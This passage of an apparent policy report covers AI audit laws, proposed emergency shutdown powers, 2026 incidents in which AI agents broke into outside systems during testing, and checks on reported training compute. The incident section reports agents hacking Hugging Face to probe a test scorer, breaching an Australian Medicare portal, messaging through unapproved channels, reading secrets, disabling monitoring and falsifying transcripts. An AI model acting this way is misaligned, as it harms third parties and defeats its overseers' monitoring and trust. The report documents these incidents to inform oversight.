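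Unlike California, Illinois has made annual audits compulsory. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The audits don't start until 2028, so there are no results yet. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would require the largest developers to retain licensed auditors who report to federal overseers.

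### What California may do next

On 18 September, within days of signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It brought forward the deadline for the criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the deadline for the register from January 2029 to December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on placing auditors inside AI laboratories and on a "kill switch" for frontier models. He had vetoed a bill that included a kill switch two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Attacks by AI agents on outside companies changed either his mind or at least the politics of the issue.

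The Government Operations Agency gave the advice in a November report. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who contributed, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature enacts them. The table compares them with current law.

| | California law as enacted | Recommendations of November 2026 |
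|---|---|---|
| Must large developers undergo an audit? | No | Yes, during training, development and deployment |
| Who sets safety standards for models? | Developers, in their published frameworks | The state sets a minimum |
| Does the state license auditors? | It will designate some and register others | Yes, and it could revoke the licence |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Possibly state officials |
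| Must auditors give regulators unredacted findings? | No | Yes |
| How soon must developers report serious incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe |
| Can the state order an emergency shutdown? | No | Yes, subject to court review |

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes state assignment of auditors only as an option to consider. The Gujarat experiment supports the idea, though it tested random assignment only in combination with other changes. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Because METR takes no money from developers, changing who pays auditors would not relieve that pressure on it, but state assignment would, provided that developers could not reject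 the assigned auditor or give it worse access than one they preferred.

If auditors had to give regulators unredacted findings, officials could read evidence of the kind that Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

Another proposal would finance CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The surcharge would be a small tax on the industry if audits were compulsory, but it would discourage developers from buying audits if they stayed voluntary.

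### Limits on a shutdown order

The power to shut down a company's main product is the most dangerous of the recommended powers, because officials could cost the company a fortune by mistake or use an order to destroy a political enemy. The proposal includes several safeguards against unjustified orders, and a hypothetical case shows how they would work.

Under California's proposal, if an auditor reported that AI agents inside a company had obtained passwords for a hospital network, the developer would have to act first. The state would step in only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to lives, when the company could not or would not contain the danger, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would also need compelling evidence of an imminent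 catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model.

They would then have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The options include restricting access to the system, disabling its agents, stopping a training run and, as a last resort, shutting everything down. For example, if the agents could do $10 billion of damage, disabling them for five days would cost the developer $10 million and prevent 90% of the expected damage, while a complete shutdown would cost $150 million and prevent all of it.

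If a shutdown were the only option, it would be worth its cost whenever the chance of a real threat exceeded 1.5% ($150 million divided by $10 billion), a threshold so low that many false alarms would meet it. With the milder option available, the shutdown costs an extra $140 million and prevents at most a further $1 billion of damage, so it is worth ordering only if the chance exceeds 14%. The rule therefore protects a developer mainly when the evidence is weak, which is when an accusation is most likely to be wrong.

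However, this protection depends on how the test is worded. UA.News describes it as the least restrictive measure sufficient to eliminate the threat. Disabling the agents leaves 10% of the expected damage, so an official who wanted a shutdown could argue that nothing milder would eliminate the threat. A law that asked officials to weigh the remaining risk against the losses a shutdown would cause would be harder to abuse, but it would give them more to argue about in an emergency.

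The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it while the case is pending. Delaying court review makes sense if agents can do serious damage overnight, but an innocent developer would bear the cost of the state's mistake until a judge intervened. At a cost of $30 million a day, a hearing within two days instead of ten would save the developer $240 million. Compensating developers for mistaken orders would also help, and would give officials a reason to check their evidence.

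The judge would need more reliable evidence than the officials' own account, and an auditor's unredacted findings could provide it. A rule could also limit shutdowns to, say, three days unless an independent auditor confirms the threat, which would work like the requirement for two monitors to agree. But the state would license that auditor, and an auditor that fears losing its licence may confirm any danger the governor has already announced, just as one that depends on a developer for access may be too lenient. The grounds for revoking a licence should therefore be narrow and should not include disagreeing with the state in court.

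The state would also have to lift an order once the danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate each case. If it published how many orders were mistaken, outsiders would at last have some evidence of how often a state monitor raises false alarms about AI. Someone other than the officials who sought an order should decide whether it was mistaken.

These safeguards suit emergencies. The recommendations also include a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. That risk would probably build up over months, so "imminent" is a poor test for it, and officials would have to judge how dangerous a research programme might become. There is a stronger case here for acting before the evidence is compelling, but also a greater risk of restraining a company for no good reason. To apply the limit, the state would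 rely partly on developers' own reports of how much compute they devote to automated research.

A shutdown order also can't reach every model. According to Al Bayan, the report concedes that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers. Independent testers would periodically check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, but if one did escape, even a fair order would come too late.

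### Expertise and speed

Critics doubt that officials know enough to use such powers well, and the FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX supports that doubt. A state that licenses auditors needs fewer experts of its own, but it still needs some to tell good auditors from bad ones, which in practice means repeating some of the audits.

Evaluation also takes a wide range of skills. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues list expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A state agency could hardly employ experts in all these fields, which is a decent argument for using outside auditors. But it seems to need at least a few officials who can read a training log and question an auditor about it.

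In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and the power to block a release. His support is more credible because Anthropic would have to obey such a regulator, although smaller competitors would find heavy requirements harder to meet.

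The complaint about slowness is mostly right. Almost a year and a half passed between the March 2025 version of SB 813 and its enactment, and the state does not have to publish its criteria for auditors until May 2027. Developers will have replaced their models several times by then. Hadfield's division of labour helps because auditors can update their tests while the legal goal stays the same. Newsom's order cut eight months from one deadline and 13 from the other, which shows that an executive can also speed up the process. Waiting has some value too, because a test written into law in March 2025 would probably not have covered groups of agents breaking into other companies.

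Incident reporting depends more on clear definitions than on technical skill. Jefferson Public Radio notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for the incidents developers must report, and Newsom's order specifically asked how to include losses of control like those of the summer. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes a 48-hour deadline as a significant reduction, but the shorter deadline would achieve little if the definition still excluded the most informative incidents. A very short deadline also leads to honest mistakes in reports, which developers should be able to correct without penalty.

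### Politics, leaks and capture

A state authority doesn't compete with the companies it checks, but it answers to politicians who need votes. Governor Newsom may well run for president and has attacked Trump for leaving AI regulation to the companies. Even if he is right about the policy, he could have a personal interest in being seen to shut something down. Politicians can also push an authority to be lenient. A governor could just as easily protect a large employer, and the accounting board's unusually good inspection results came after its political overseers had replaced most of its members.

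The commission that legislators removed from SB 813 would have offered some protection against private pressure from a governor. Its members would have served four-year terms and included the Attorney General, an academic and representatives of workers, civil society and AI businesses. An agency whose head the governor can fire at will has less protection, so court review of its decisions is more important.

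Leaks are a reasonable fear. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public-records law, so competitors can't obtain them through a records request, but the exemption doesn't protect against hackers or an official who later joins a rival. Unredacted audit findings would be a much more attractive target than summaries. The state could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, and keeping only its conclusions. But a regulator that keeps no evidence would struggle to defend its decision in court. Leaving a sealed copy with the court might be the best compromise.

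Capture is harder to prevent because the field is so small that the same people move between its institutions. The Carnegie study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. Dean Ball, who argued for private governance, advised on the study and now works at OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone biased their advice, and a state that refused to hire people with industry experience would have few candidates left. But they make the removal of the waiting period from AB 1405 look like a serious omission.

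Compulsory audits could also make companies less open. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries about voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both problems are real, but the first is easier to tolerate, because auditors can catch a reluctant developer in a lie if they have its complete logs, and they may never ask a friendly developer for them.

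### Insurers as monitors

AI Frontiers argues that licensing does not fix the basic flaw in these schemes, which is that developers usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a financial reason to assess models accurately, because they would have to pay for the damage if they misjudged a dangerous one.

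The idea has precedents in the boiler owners' company in Mannheim and the insurers of American reactors. An insurer also has a reason to avoid false accusations, because a safe developer charged as if it were dangerous can switch to another insurer. Insurance therefore penalizes a monitor for both false accusations and missed violations, whereas Bova and colleagues' vigilant pay penalizes it only for missed violations.

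An insurer cares only about losses up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a $5 million inspection would lower the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. The inspection would save society $100 million in expected damage. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion would save only $2 million, so it would not pay for the inspection. Requiring larger policies would help only up to the amount that insurers' capital can cover. An insurer with too little capital to cover its policies could collect premiums for years and then go bankrupt in the disaster, which gives it much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants another contract.

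Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. A flaw in one widely used model could cause claims against many policyholders at once, so insurers could not rely on premiums from unaffected policyholders to cover the losses. Insurers would also normally keep what they learned to themselves. A higher premium might make a developer behave better, but the public and the regulator would not learn of the violations its insurer found.

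Less drastic measures can also stop developers from choosing a lenient checker. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Jefferson Public Radio says Anthropic has also endorsed. A pool gives nobody a direct stake in an audit's accuracy, so it would still need repeat checks and a penalty for bad work. Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud or damaged computer systems, because claims would soon show which insurers judged well. For a disaster too large for any policy to cover, the state would have to set the safety standard itself and require insurers to report developers that fell short.

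## Who discovered the AI incidents of 2026

Regulators and insurers can respond only to incidents that somebody has noticed and reported. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. In the cases below, this happened while developers or outside evaluators were training or testing the agents. These cases give some idea of who notices when a developer loses control of a model, how soon the victims find out, and whether anyone checks the developer's account.

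In the table, a dash means that the accounts discussed below don't settle the point.

| Incident | Date of event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew | Who checked the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Attack by 13 July, culprit on 20 July | Attack on 16 July, culprit on 21 July | METR and Redwood in part; CrowdStrike for OpenAI |
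| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in old records | By 12 August | 11 September | Late September | Australian government, under way |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic, in old records | By 30 July | – | 30 July | – |
| OpenAI model in a test by Irregular | – | Irregular | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Irregular itself |
| Meta model in a test by Irregular | – | Probably Irregular | By 6 August | – | 6 August | – |
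| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | From 25 July | The institute, on 28 July | OpenAI on 3 August | – | By 4 August | The institute itself |
| New South Wales government | Around 1 October | OpenAI, by live monitoring | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | – |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company, which uses language models to sort its security alerts, detected the intrusion through a combination of signals. It then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. The safety filters on commercial models had blocked this work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

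Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but not whose they were. It said so, accused nobody and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The rest of the chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Hugging Face might have traced the agents to OpenAI eventually, but comparing the two sets of evidence confirmed the link within a day. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. The Record pointed out that OpenAI did not say in this first announcement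 how long the agents had had access before anyone noticed.

OpenAI had received several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents through an unapproved channel. Staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to a cybersecurity test and decided they did not need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened some restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

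According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was. The company admits that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. An outside monitor with access to OpenAI's alerts could have seen such signals weeks before the attack. It might not have judged them any better, though, since staff who knew the systems well had reviewed one alert and let the test continue.

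### What developers found in old records

The Medicare breach took much longer to discover. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of training and test runs. The company began the review after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

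OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia about the breach, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then raised the breach at the United Nations General Assembly.

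At least 83 days therefore passed before anyone at the affected agency could have read about the breach. OpenAI did not know about it for up to 54 of those days, and knew for at least 29 without telling the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

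If so, Australia depended on OpenAI for the details as well as the discovery. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the model consulted. The government's own review could resolve this from the server's logs, if the agency kept them.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI.

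Anthropic also found breaches in its own test records. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the company disclosed them on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April, so the oldest breach may have gone unreported for three months or more. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. This is reassuring only if the search was good at finding breaches, which outsiders could judge by testing it on known cases.

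Few outsiders could carry out such a search. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to review around 50 petabytes of data. METR used $400,000 of credits for its whole investigation of the Hugging Face attack, less than OpenAI was spending each day.

### Incidents in tests run by outsiders

Outside evaluators also discovered some incidents, but in tests they had set up themselves. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases on 4 August. In one, the UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills on simulated networks. On 28 July, three days after the tests began, the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. The institute contained the activity within about an hour and later counted 19 events in which models had gone beyond the permitted test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6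 Sol, and the rest another developer's models.

In one of OpenAI's two events, its agent used an access token that the other developer's agent had left exposed. Someone who traced only the token could easily have blamed the wrong company. The institute could tell the agents apart because it had run the tests.

The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. That is longer than the 48 hours California's advisers would give developers to report serious incidents, though these events may not have been serious enough for that deadline to apply.

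In the other case, Irregular, a contractor that tests models' cybersecurity skills, mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website with the same address as the test's fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. When OpenAI published its account, the affected parties had been informed, but Irregular had not finished its own audit.

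Irregular also told other developers about related incidents in the same environment. On 6 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, and likewise blamed a misconfiguration, according to a news brief on SHOOTonline. Google also had a case in Irregular's tests, but the table omits it because its date and discoverer are unconfirmed. ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular's misconfigurations. When a whole industry relies on the same evaluator, one contractor's mistake can be repeated across several clients, as partly happened in these cases.

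### What METR could see

METR and Redwood Research carried out the most detailed outside check of any of these incidents. OpenAI requested it and chose the period it covered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, analysed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems.

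For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that their set covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a sensible way to check whether OpenAI had left much out, and other auditors could copy it.

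The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had used the unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also gave a better account of the motive. Hugging Face's investigators had inferred from their own evidence that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) also cleared the test's maintainers of any involvement. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers, a distinction that would have been hard to draw from Hugging Face's logs.

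These findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart, and its summaries were sometimes too charitable to the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. The falsifications that METR found were obvious, but it could have missed subtler ones.

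The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, the events in May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The evidence for when OpenAI's staff noticed each warning is therefore mostly OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face could confirm when OpenAI contacted it in July, but not what anyone at OpenAI understood in May or June. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was not an independent investigator in the same sense.

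METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggested going further and legally requiring companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. A voluntary inquiry can start quickly, as METR was inside OpenAI within ten days of the first announcement, but the company decides which questions the investigators may answer.

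### California's lawsuit

State officials have tried to obtain the records that METR's inquiry left out. On 4 August, state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all materials on any earlier incident in which one of its models had entered a computer system without authorisation (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The request was very broad, but the officials could not have narrowed it without already knowing which incidents to ask about. California followed with a subpoena in October.

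On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and that unsafe testing had created a public nuisance. Bonta's office calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The warnings in OpenAI's chronology partly support this claim, especially the compromise that staff found on 5 July. But those warnings concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and they do not by themselves show that the company should have expected an attack on another company's systems.

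Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The number comes from OpenAI, which had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, which also reports OpenAI's disclosure to Bonta. OpenAI had also said in October that it had notified more than 100 organisations. The two totals don't necessarily conflict, because one incident can affect several organisations.

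OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it would keep working with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI's competitors have had incidents too, but this doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading.

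The count of 80 is weak evidence that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks, and OpenAI's search goes back to November 2025. If courts and journalists compare only totals, developers will have a reason to search less. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating promptly reported incidents more leniently than concealed ones.

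The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI says it spends on its review in a day. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. No court has ruled on any of this. Even before a verdict, the state may be able to obtain internal messages showing who at OpenAI knew what in May and June.

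### Counting the detectors and the delays

Developers discovered three of the seven cases in the table, all through their own records or monitoring. Irregular discovered one and probably a second, and the British institute and a victim discovered one each. No developer discovered a competitor's incident. The Los Angeles Times calls Hugging Face a rival of OpenAI, but Hugging Face noticed the attack in its own logs and was not monitoring OpenAI. The British institute noticed a problem in its own tests and did not catch a developer hiding something.

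This is weak evidence about how well rivals or regulators would detect such incidents, because they had no access to the relevant records. It does show that detection depends heavily on access. Victims have some of the evidence, but they vary in how well they can detect an incident. Hugging Face is a technology company with automated monitoring, while Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. Most organisations that an agent might reach are probably more like Services Australia.

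The delays are also hard to compare because several cases have no date for the event. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it linked them to the attack there, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it, while nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Either that difference or the work of sorting through a huge number of old test runs could explain the longer delay, and we can't tell from these two cases which mattered more.

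The biggest problem with this evidence is that it excludes incidents nobody noticed. Developers hold most of the records that could reveal them, and decide how thoroughly to search and what to publish. Even those records may have gaps. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. In October, OpenAI said some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

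A second search of the same records could give at least a rough estimate of how many incidents the first one missed. Suppose a developer finds 80 incidents, and an auditor who hasn't seen the developer's list finds 50, of which 40 are on it. The developer has found 80% of the auditor's incidents. If it also found 80% of all incidents, there were about 100, and about ten remain unknown to both. If the developer and the auditor use the same software, they will tend to miss the same incidents and the estimate will be too low. Comparing the developer's list with victims' logs would reduce this problem, but only for victims that kept logs and knew to check them.

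## Checking a developer's reported training compute

A monitor can calculate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Comparing the two results can reveal a mistaken figure.

### Two calculations

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the first formula:

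*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second formula uses the hardware:

*training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second together perform 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would need about 65 days to reach the same total.

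The first formula leaves out some details, but they seldom change the result much. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation.

Using the wrong parameter count causes much larger errors. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A monitor who counted all the parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the European threshold of 10^25.

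In the hardware formula, utilisation is the hardest number for an outsider to know. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, says in its guide *Estimation* that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50%. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20 to 60%, which would put the 65-day run between 1.8 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The result also depends on the number format, because chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

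### What a gap between them proves

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically give results within a factor of two of each other, even when some of the inputs are guesses. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

Smaller gaps often have innocent causes. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The developer counted only the operations the model needed, while a monitor measuring the chips' activity would also count the repeats. A gap like this is a reason to ask how the developer counted, but not to accuse it of misreporting.

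A check that allows for honest discrepancies also misses some false reports. If the check accepts any figure within a factor of two, a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could report 0.95 × 10^25, just under the European threshold, and still pass.

Agreement between the two calculations does not prove that the report is true, because both usually start from the developer's own numbers. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used 15 trillion tokens but reports 3 trillion. It also claims that training took up only 20% of its chip time and that the chips spent the rest serving customers. Both formulas then give 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the true figure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer with its own data centre could misreport the split between training and serving in this way. To detect this, the monitor needs evidence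 that did not come from the developer.

### What honest developers count differently

Developers can also disagree about which operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that there was no standard method and proposed counting only pre-training. Research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a total that included fine-tuning would keep changing.

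Reinforcement learning has weakened this argument. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. They estimated that post-training used about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, though DeepSeek's later figures imply only about 5% of chip time. Even a small share can matter, because training a model to reason often improves it more per operation than other kinds of post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

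Erben and colleagues would rather not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, because developers can reuse the data and an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it. They accept, however, that the recital to the EU AI Act mentions synthetic data.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including the compute used to train the stronger "teacher" model in distillation. Otherwise a developer could put most of its compute into the teacher and report only the small amount used in the final step.

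Suppose a developer spends 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 0.3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 0.2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data with its own larger model. Training the larger model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Both, plus generating synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 |
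| All of these, plus training the larger model | 5.1 × 10^25 |

The same project can be above or below the European threshold, depending on the rule for counting compute. A rival could add up all the compute correctly and still make an unfounded claim if the law did not require the developer to include the larger model's compute.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover models made smaller by distillation or by storing their parameters less precisely. The compute counted for such a model must include the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

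Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on R1's outputs. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out R1's training. But DeepSeek later put the cost of R1 at $294,000, so including it would raise the budget by only about 5%. The loophole is real, but a developer with a much more expensive teacher model would illustrate it better.

Reusing existing models causes further disputes over what to count. Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to train freely available models because anyone can use them. They suggest still counting models that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within six months, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model and leave most of the compute out of its report. If a developer combines ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, the total could be counted as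 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest single figure for simplicity, but admit that this could help developers hide compute.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

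Casper and colleagues would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society from the compute count, so that developers don't avoid safety training to stay under a threshold. Erben and colleagues object that safety techniques can also make a model more capable. The exemption would be hard to police, because chip records show how many operations a developer performed but not why.

An itemised report would resolve many of these disputes. Casper and colleagues propose that developers list each activity with its purpose, calculation, estimates and exemptions. A monitor could then recalculate the total under a different rule without assuming that the developer lied. They also propose a separate threshold for cost. Auditors can check the cost against invoices when a developer has bought services from a company that doesn't disclose its compute.

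European developers already have to explain how they estimated compute when they notify the Commission, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The guidelines let them base the estimate on either chip usage or the model's architecture (BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*). Erben and colleagues would require both estimates, which would add little burden for an honest developer and make careless mistakes easier to spot.

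### Where a monitor can get evidence

The table compares the main sources. The errors are rough judgements for the compute of a single model.

| Evidence | Who can obtain it | Likely error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | Auditors by contract, state authorities by law | Up to a factor of two if the logs are honest | Forged records and undeclared runs |
| Compute provider's billing and usage data | The provider; others with the customer's consent or legal powers | A factor of two or three, more if the customer mixes training with other work | Runs on other companies' chips or the developer's own |
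| Chip sales | Anyone in outline, state authorities in detail | Often a factor of ten or more | What the owner did with the chips |
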